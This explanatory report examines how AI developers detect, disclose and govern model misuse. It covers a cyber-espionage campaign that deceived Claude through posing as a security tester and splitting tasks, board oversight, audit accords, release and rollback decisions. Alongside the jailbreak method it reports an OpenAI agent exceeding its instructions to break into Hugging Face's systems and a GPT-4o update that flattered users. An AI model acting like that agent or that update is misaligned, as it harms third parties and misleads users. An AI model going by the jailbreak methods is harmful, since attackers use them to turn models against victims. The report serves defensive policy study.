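Anthropic itself found the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, described the discovery at a hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and staff began to investigate. When a congressman asked why it had taken so long, Graham said the group had hidden its location behind a private network, split up its tasks and deceived the model.

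Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also collected technical indicators (traces of an attacker, such as network addresses) and took steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it had threat-sharing agreements. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about eight weeks after Anthropic detected it.

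Recipients could respond differently depending on which version of the information they received. A company that learned it was a target could look for the intruders and change its passwords. Another AI developer could search its own records for the same indicators. This mattered because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not whether it was using other models too.

The public report contains no technical indicators. A hospital's security team could learn from it how such an attack unfolds and prepare for one, but could not use it to block this particular group. Outside experts could not use it to check the attribution to China either. At the hearing, Graham cited as evidence the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets, and pauses in its activity that matched Chinese lunch breaks and public holidays. Publishing details of the infrastructure would have let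 others test the attribution, but would also have shown the group what Anthropic had found.

The report may also have taught criminals something, since it confirmed that posing as a security tester had worked for a time. Anthropic judged that openness would help defenders more. Despite eight weeks of preparation, the report contained an error, which Anthropic corrected a day after publication. It had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands in total at the peak, often several per second.

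Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. The entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links to an Anthropic report from September 2026 tagged with the codes of 37 groups.

### What developers must tell governments

No law required Anthropic to publish its report. Current duties are to report to government, and they differ most in what counts as an incident.

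| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, when the underlying legal duties began |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
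| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

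In both states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is best placed to act, such as the police. The EU deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved.

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, while California's is 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's deadline "a marked departure", but both states use the same narrow definition of an incident. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. If the event is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight.

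The espionage campaign would probably not have met that test, even if both laws had been in force. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests damage on that scale, and human operators approved the main steps, including the use of stolen passwords. In that case, New York's shorter deadline would not have mattered, because the developer would not have had to report the campaign.

The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model helped to cause, without requiring as much damage. A developer could have to report a similar campaign within five days. The EU duties had begun six weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign, and the company had signed the code. Its public accounts mention only "authorities", so it is unclear whether they included the AI Office.

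A report filed on a short deadline will also be incomplete. Five days after detection, Anthropic was halfway through its ten-day response. Both US laws therefore let a developer amend its report later, and the EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that.

Other kinds of misuse fall outside the US incident laws. Someone could use a model to make thousands of sexual images of real people without triggering a report in either state. A separate federal law requires online services to report sexual images of children that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

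Governments also want to know about dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. California and New York require the largest developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers can also volunteer more information. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal briefings in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or early red-team results.

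None of this replaces an emergency response. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after the event, from incident response, in which the company and the people affected share information while they contain the damage. If Heron's developer waited 15 days to tell the hospitals, it could report to California on time while the hospitals' files were still locked.

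### A clearinghouse for software flaws

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. He had postponed the order two weeks earlier over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The Treasury is responsible for the clearinghouse, together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

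Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists its tasks as coordinating searches for software flaws so that participants do not interfere with each other, confirming that the flaws are real, and deciding which fixes to release first.

Suppose Heron and a rival's model both find the same flaw in software that runs hospital pumps, along with hundreds of less serious ones. Without coordination, the software's maker might receive two sets of reports and waste days sorting through them. The clearinghouse could combine the reports, check the pump flaw and prioritize its repair.

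Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about weaknesses in AI models, while the clearinghouse handles weaknesses in other software that models can help people find. The clearinghouse could close off one way for criminals to break into a hospital's computer systems, but the order does not make it a place to report the criminals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order gave few details of how the clearinghouse would work.

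### Secrets, privacy and fear of liability

At the December 2025 hearing, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles asked how AI companies could share information when so much of it was commercially valuable. Threat indicators are easier to share, because a list of an attacker's network addresses reveals little about how a company trains its models. Details of an unreleased model's abilities are more sensitive. California and New York allow developers to remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from the documents they publish. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

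A working jailbreak or a detailed threat profile can help attackers as much as defenders. NIST suggests matching the level of detail to the audience, so the most sensitive material might go only to national security agencies. The espionage case roughly followed this pattern, in that partners received indicators and everyone else received a general account.

Users' privacy is harder to protect, because a developer can find misuse only by examining what people do with its model. The developer can limit the intrusion by having staff read only what automatic filters flag, and by sharing an attacker's methods and network addresses rather than whole conversations. Even so, a company could mistake a security engineer's legitimate work for an attack and add the engineer to a list that several companies use. The engineer would then lose access to all of their models.

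Companies also worry that a candid warning will become evidence against them. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but other officials may still see them. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for breaking the law. A company that expects this may let its lawyers write a report that is accurate but not very helpful. However, a large developer that fails to report an incident in New York risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

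The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information responsibly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman, warned at the December hearing that the act would expire the following month and called for a ten-year extension. Even if extended, the act would give a developer much firmer protection for warning its rivals about a hacker than for warning them about a user asking how to grow a pathogen.

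### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about a jailbreak leaves both companies free to set their own prices and release what they like. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier, because customers would get new products later. A company that describes the dangerous abilities of an unreleased model to a rival also reveals something about its plans.

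On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The complaint does not concern the exchange of warnings about misuse. Similar public statements are also weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed document.

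Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Experience supports Altman's view on technical warnings, because the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement in 2025 without waiting for a waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about slowing down together, where the legal risk is greater.

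*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could confirm, for instance, that companies may exchange jailbreaks and attackers' network addresses but not prices or release dates. The 2015 cyber law explicitly exempted the sharing of threat indicators from antitrust law. Guidance would protect companies less, because it tells them how regulators intend to act but does not stop private customers from suing.

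## What can a board of directors do about misuse risk?

A warning about misuse helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, which may mean postponing a product the company is counting on. The managers who decide on a launch usually gain from it. They may own shares, have promised the product to customers, or fear that a rival will release first. If the test results for Heron are ambiguous, the people reading them have a reason to interpret them favorably.

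The board of directors supervises the company's managers and can replace the chief executive. Most directors don't work for the company full time, so they can judge a launch with more detachment, though they also know less about it. The board can decide in advance what evidence a release requires, authorize staff to block dangerous users immediately, and reserve the riskiest decisions for itself. These rules need to be set ahead of time because a board that meets every few months can't review every update or decide urgently whether to block a criminal group.

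### An arrangement borrowed from banking

Banks have a similar problem with traders, whose bonuses grow with the risks they take. Many banks responded with an arrangement called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, explained in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) how AI developers could copy it.

At Heron's developer, the product team, as the first line, would build the safeguards and be accountable for the risk. A separate risk team, the second line, would set the rules and challenge the product team's conclusions. Internal auditors, the third line, would examine both teams' work and report directly to the board, so that the chief executive could not soften their findings.

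Suppose the product team reports that Heron's filters stop 95% of requests for attack code. The risk team should ask whether the test included attacks split into small, innocent-looking tasks. The auditors would check whether the risk team asked and whether the answer affected the release decision.

Schuett made the case for the third line in a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, arguing that auditors could expose practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach outside management. He also conceded that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an auditor has to be able to recognise a bad practice. Recognising one is hard in a field where people still disagree about what good practice is.

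The three lines of defence also have to fail independently. If each misses a fifth of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of those problems (0.2³) will get past all three. If all three rely on the same flawed test, they may miss the same problems, in which case the figure stays at 20%. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks, partly because the staff who did the checking lacked the status to challenge those who brought in revenue.

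A company can also reorganise its second line at any time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. A board with its own auditors could check which account is right, which outsiders cannot easily do.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, includes a version of this arrangement. Its signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

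Zuckerberg drafted the accord and circulated it before the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence matters more than most because the company develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

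The text sets out four layers of control in less than 400 words and gives no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table combines the layers with dates from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's later article on the timetable.

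| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
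| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Earlier pledges lacked the fourth layer. The committee is to hear from the auditors and the teams running the controls, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If it hears from them directly, a chief executive will find it harder to keep bad results from the directors. But this layer also has the weakest deadline, because a company that doesn't hold the meeting in January can say it aimed to.

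The accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed, but doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a release. It doesn't specify how to choose the members or test their independence. It also lets each company decide how serious a problem must be to delay a model. The threats named in the first layer don't include sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent, although a company could add them to its own controls.

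Outside opinion on the accord is divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asked who would punish a company that did not comply, but he still thought a company could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

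### What an outside auditor would check

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose Heron's developer designs a filter to catch single requests for attack code, and the filter catches nearly all of them. An auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though a gang can get past it by splitting the work across several requests. To find that gap, someone has to examine the filter's design as well as its operation.

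The accord allows companies to hire either an auditor or an evaluator, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks an assessment needs both. She explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while audit firms have experience checking controls and evidence. If a company hired only an audit firm, it might get a thorough review of its paperwork but learn little about Heron. A red team working alone might discover that Heron is dangerous but not why nobody inside the company had noticed.

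Desai also identifies a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design Heron's safeguards could therefore later audit them. The developer could also agree a narrow scope that left out biological risks, and customers might read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole model. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. But she proposes an inexpensive remedy, in which reports give their scope, methods and limits, and auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start.

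Financial auditing once had a similar weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The accord has no equivalent of these rules, so management can choose the firm that will judge its controls.

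Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of the gaps. But the companies would then be writing the standards they are audited against. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework".

### Who can stop a release at three companies

OpenAI has given a board committee the clearest power over releases. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September it made the committee independent of management and gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. The committee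 can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

The Foundation's board appoints both the committee and the directors of the business. When the new structure began, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the business's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board but could attend meetings of the other. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company's leaders, rather than the committee, ordinarily make the first decision about whether to release a model. A group of staff advises them, and the board can reverse their decision.

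**Anthropic** has a less direct arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In 2023, Anthropic said the Trust would gain, in stages, the right to elect a majority of the company's directors. The Trust cannot veto a model, so if the trustees thought Anthropic was releasing dangerous models, they would have to elect directors who would stop the releases, which could take months. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

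Managers make the release decision. Under the safety framework that Anthropic published in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but don't need their approval. The officer at that time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. He understood the models as well as anyone, but he was checking the risks of research he helped to lead.

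**Meta's** board has been the least involved of the three. The company's 2025 safety framework left release decisions to a review led by senior managers and gave the board no formal role. Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and his special shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. The accord's fourth layer would therefore change more at Meta than at OpenAI.

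Meta agreed to similar oversight in 2019, when it was still called Facebook, as part of a $5 billion settlement of a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board, with members chosen by an independent nominating committee, and regular reviews by an outside assessor. Zuckerberg also had to certify compliance personally and could face penalties for a false statement. The accord he drafted seven years later also has a board committee and an outside assessor, but it doesn't require independent nomination or personal certification, and no regulator enforces it.

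### What the law already expects

The EU's code of practice follows the banking model closely. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts: overseeing the risk, owning it, monitoring it, and assuring the board that the arrangement works. The code suggests a board committee for oversight and a head of internal audit for assurance. The executive who monitors the risk must not also run the activities that create it, such as research or product development. By that standard, a chief scientist should not be the only executive checking the risks of a release. Signatories also agree to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and access to information.

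California's SB 53 requires less detail. A developer's safety framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't prescribe a structure. A developer could comply with a strong board committee or with one senior manager.

SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and to pass those reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company can leave that director out. An engineer who thinks Heron's safeguards are failing therefore has a legal route to the board that doesn't depend on their manager. The route is slow, and it covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so an engineer worried about fake sexual images of real people would probably need another one.

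General company law reaches further than either of these, though less predictably. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. The courts set out the duty in a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system to alert them to serious problems, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Bad judgement alone is not enough, so most of these claims fail.

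The cases that courts allow to proceed tend to concern the one risk a company must not neglect. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim over Boeing's 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

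A shareholder could argue that a model developer's board must oversee misuse risk just as an ice-cream maker's board must oversee contamination risk. The comparison is imperfect because the Delaware duty mainly concerns a company's own compliance with the law. Blue Bell had to follow food safety rules, whereas a gang that uses Heron to rob a hospital is the one breaking the law. SB 53 narrows this difference by giving developers a legal duty to follow their safety frameworks. A board that never asks whether the company is following its framework is then ignoring a legal risk, and its directors have more reason to worry about a lawsuit. A broken promise under the accord would be much weaker grounds for a lawsuit.

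Company law also leaves directors free to be cautious. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, even one that costs money. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of shareholders against a stated public purpose and the people the company affects. A board that delayed Heron for two months on good evidence would face little legal risk, and pressure from investors and staff would be a more serious obstacle.

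### Would a board use its power?

Directors first have to understand what they are told. In September 2024, the four members of OpenAI's committee were a professor of machine learning (Kolter), a former head of the National Security Agency, a technology executive and a lawyer. They were well placed to question tests of hacking ability, but none was a biologist, so on biological weapons they would have depended on staff or outside advisers. A committee can hire its own experts if it has a budget that management doesn't control.

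Even a board with good advisers needs to be told about risks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. More recently, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. This was not misuse, because the agent had exceeded its instructions, but warnings about misuse would have to reach the board through the same company. A board committee that sees only management's summary may not learn that anyone objected. It could instead ask for the red team's full report and meet the team without executives present.

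Independence is harder to arrange. US stock exchanges' definitions of an independent director exclude employees and people with certain business ties to the company, but owning shares doesn't disqualify anyone. A large investor who wants Heron on sale before the next financial results could therefore count as independent. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, and can replace directors who oppose them.

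In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors pushed for his return, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Even so, the episode showed that employees and investors can force a board to reverse a decision it has full legal authority to make. Delaying one model is a smaller step than dismissing a founder and might meet less resistance.

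There is no clear public example of a board stopping or changing a release because of misuse risk. OpenAI said its committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024, but reported no resulting change. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns from the company's researchers and does not mention the board.

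This record may mean that managers fix problems before a meeting because they expect directors to ask about them, in which case the committee is working without using its veto. It may also mean that directors approve whatever management proposes. A company could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing, after a suitable delay, how many releases its committee reviewed and how many it sent back, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

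## When should a release be delayed, limited or rolled back?

NIST advises developers to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards are applied (the residual risk) and compare it with the most risk they are willing to accept (their risk tolerance). If the residual risk is higher than their tolerance, they should consider changing or delaying the release.

The estimate depends on the release plan as well as the model. Offering Heron to 50 security companies carries less risk than offering it to anyone with a credit card, because fewer criminals will get access. Letting customers retrain Heron on their own data adds risk, because they could train away its refusals. NIST therefore asks developers to record the level of access and the expected risk for each plan. If developers then add safeguards, NIST suggests that the red team repeat its tests before release.

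NIST also suggests a margin of safety in case the real risk is higher than the estimate. A red team might have two weeks to attack Heron, but criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. They can also exchange jailbreaks and connect the model to tools that did not exist when the company tested it. NIST recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but gives no figure.

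### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of serious attack. Without Heron, one attempt succeeds. With an unprotected Heron, five would succeed, so the model would add four. Tests suggest that the safeguards would prevent 90% of those added successes, leaving 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. The developer multiplies this by three as a margin of safety, which gives 1.2. The developer had decided beforehand to accept no more than one added success a year, so it must delay the release.

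The developer then considers selling Heron only to users it has checked. Some criminals get through the checks and make 200 attempts with the model. The other 800 attempts are made without Heron, so it adds no successes there. With the same safeguards, Heron now adds 0.08 successes a year, or 0.24 with the margin, so the limited release can go ahead.

| Plan | Attempts using Heron | Added successes a year | With threefold margin | Within tolerance of 1? |
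|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, safeguards stop 90% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |
| Public service, safeguards stop 92% | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Checked users only, safeguards stop 90% | 200 | 0.08 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Open weights, safeguards removed | 1,000 | 4 | 12 | No |

The public release narrowly fails. It would pass with slightly better safeguards, but it would also pass if the developer cut the margin from three to two, which gives 0.8. Changing the margin is much easier than improving the safeguards, so the developer should set both the tolerance and the margin before it sees the results. NIST asks companies to record why they concluded that a release was within their tolerance. That record would at least let directors or auditors notice a late change.

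A threefold margin covers a fairly large error. If the safeguards stopped only 70% of the added successes, Heron would add 1.2 a year, the figure the developer had allowed for. The margin would not cover a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards completely, because the model would then add four a year.

The calculation for checked users assumes that the people who pass the checks are no more dangerous than those who don't. That may be wrong, because a skilled gang can set up a convincing company, while an amateur gives up when first asked for documents. If the 800 attempts that the checks removed would all have failed anyway, the remaining 200 account for the whole 0.4, and the figure with the margin is 1.2 again.

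How much additional misuse is tolerable also has to depend on how severe the harm is. One more successful biological attack a year would be unacceptable, whereas one more successful ransomware attack a year on small businesses might be acceptable for a model that helps thousands of companies repair their software.

### What a delay should achieve

NIST suggests asking, before delaying a release, whether the developer could add more safeguards in time, whether more time would give a more reliable estimate of the risk, and whether a more limited release would be enough. In the example, the developer might spend a month improving its filters from 90% to 92%. Its estimate of 0.4 might also be so uncertain that the true figure could be 0.1 or 1.6, so more testing could change the decision in either direction.

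A delay can also give defenders time to fix software flaws before criminals get the model. It doesn't help against every kind of misuse, because some kinds, such as making fake sexual images, don't depend on flaws that defenders could fix in the weeks before launch.

Delaying a release also hurts honest users. Security engineers who could have used Heron to protect their systems have to do without it, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime.

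### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, a developer starts with a small or vetted group and widens access as evidence comes in. Heron's developer might release it first to 50 security companies, then to businesses with verified identities, and finally to the public. NIST favours staged release when it produces useful evidence without significant risk. At each stage, the developer can see how often its filters block honest engineers, how people try to get round them, and whether anyone succeeds.

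A first stage without a serious attack is weak evidence that such attacks will be rare. In the example, the developer expects 0.08 added successes a year from checked users. If that is right, and successes occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 92%. If the true figure is 0.4, five times higher, the chance is still 67%. The developer would learn more by counting near misses, such as attempts that got past one safeguard and failed at the next, because there will be many more of them.

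The early users may also behave differently from later ones. Security companies that value their access have little reason to misuse the model, so months of good behaviour from them are weak evidence of what anonymous users will do.

A staged release can begin inside the company. For models with severe risks, NIST suggests giving only some employees access, recording how they use the model, and requiring more than one employee to take part in each use. These controls make it harder for a dishonest employee to misuse the model before it goes on sale.

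### Why open weights need a separate decision

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer check who the users are. In the illustrative calculation, Heron would then add four successes a year, four times the tolerance even before the margin. The developer also couldn't end the risk by withdrawing the model, because criminals who had the weights could keep using it for as long as it remained useful to them. If Heron were instead offered as a service and added successes at the same rate, a developer that discovered the problem after three months could shut it down after one added success and prevent the rest.

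Offering a model as a service for a trial period gives only part of the evidence needed to decide whether to publish its weights. The trial shows what people try to do with the model while its safeguards are in place, but not what they could do after removing them. NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the weights. Before publishing Heron's weights, its developer would therefore need a red team to retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do.

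Open release can still pass the test if similar models are already available. Suppose criminals could use another open model, and an average of 4.8 in every 1,000 attempts already succeeded. An unprotected Heron that raised that average to 5 would add 0.2 successes per 1,000 attempts, or 0.6 with the margin, which is within the tolerance. The developer would have to test whether the other model is as useful to criminals as Heron, because the result depends on it.

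NIST also asks developers to plan how any misuse they discover will affect their decisions about future models, especially when they can't reduce access to the current one.

### What a rollback takes

The developer of a model offered as a service can still restore an earlier version or withdraw the model after release, but doing either quickly takes preparation.

Suppose a developer replaces its model Heron 1 with Heron 2, and a month later finds a gang using a reliable trick to make Heron 2 write attack code. The developer can close the gang's accounts within minutes, but other criminals may know the trick. If no filter stops it, the developer needs to be able to go back to Heron 1. It can do that only if it has kept Heron 1 and its filters in working order and has enough computers to run the model for every customer. Heron 1 also has to be safer. If the same trick works on Heron 1, rolling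 back gives customers a worse model and does little to hinder the gang.

Switching off one feature is often less disruptive than withdrawing the whole model. If the danger comes from Heron 2's ability to run programs on the internet, the developer can disable that ability and leave the rest, provided its engineers built a separate control for it. The same applies to customers' ability to retrain the model. If a cloud company also sells Heron 2, it must be able to make the change on its own servers.

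Switching customers back to Heron 1 may break products they built on Heron 2. A hospital, for example, might have tested its records system only with Heron 2. The developer can reduce this problem by reserving the right to change versions in an emergency and advising customers to test a fallback in advance. It would normally give weeks of notice before withdrawing a version, but in an emergency it may have to act first and explain later, partly because a public warning would alert other criminals to the trick.

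Somebody also needs the authority to order the rollback at any hour, without waiting for a board meeting. NIST recommends assigning clear responsibility for responding to incidents and practising the response to urgent ones. A drill might reveal that the only engineer who knows how to restore Heron 1 is away.

OpenAI rolled back a model update in April 2025 for a reason unrelated to misuse. The update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April, made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

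Detecting misuse can take much longer than rolling back a model, up to two weeks in the 2025 espionage campaign. If detection takes 14 days and a rollback takes one, halving the detection time saves a week, compared with half a day for halving the rollback time. A rollback also can't take back answers the model has already given. If one good answer would help someone make a weapon, the developer has to rely much more on the decision before release.

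### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it described as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model only to a group of partners, through Project Glasswing. According to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, the group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software.

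Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to a model to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says this was the first time the company had done so without making the model commercially available. Most outsiders could read about the tests but not repeat them. Anthropic said it didn't plan to release this model generally, but its eventual goal was to let users safely deploy models of the same class "at scale".

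By 1 September the public could use a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for approved organisations.

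This arrangement combines a public release with a limited one. Most people can use the model for ordinary work, and the checks on users apply only to its most dangerous abilities. The arrangement depends on filters that can recognise a high-risk request even when the user disguises it.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its misuse classifiers, or filters, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve these filters. The pause delayed some launches.

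In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) confirms that the pause applies to general release. A company can therefore continue to test a new model internally or with a small group while it improves the filters. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The pause ends when the classifiers improve rather than on a fixed date, which matches NIST's advice to delay a release when a safeguard is worth waiting for. But the quoted passage doesn't include how many attacks the classifiers miss or how many they would have to stop. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell when the pause ends whether Anthropic has met its standard or lowered it.

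Some outside evaluators may be able to compare the classifiers before and after the pause. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. But access to the evidence doesn't in itself give them power over the release.

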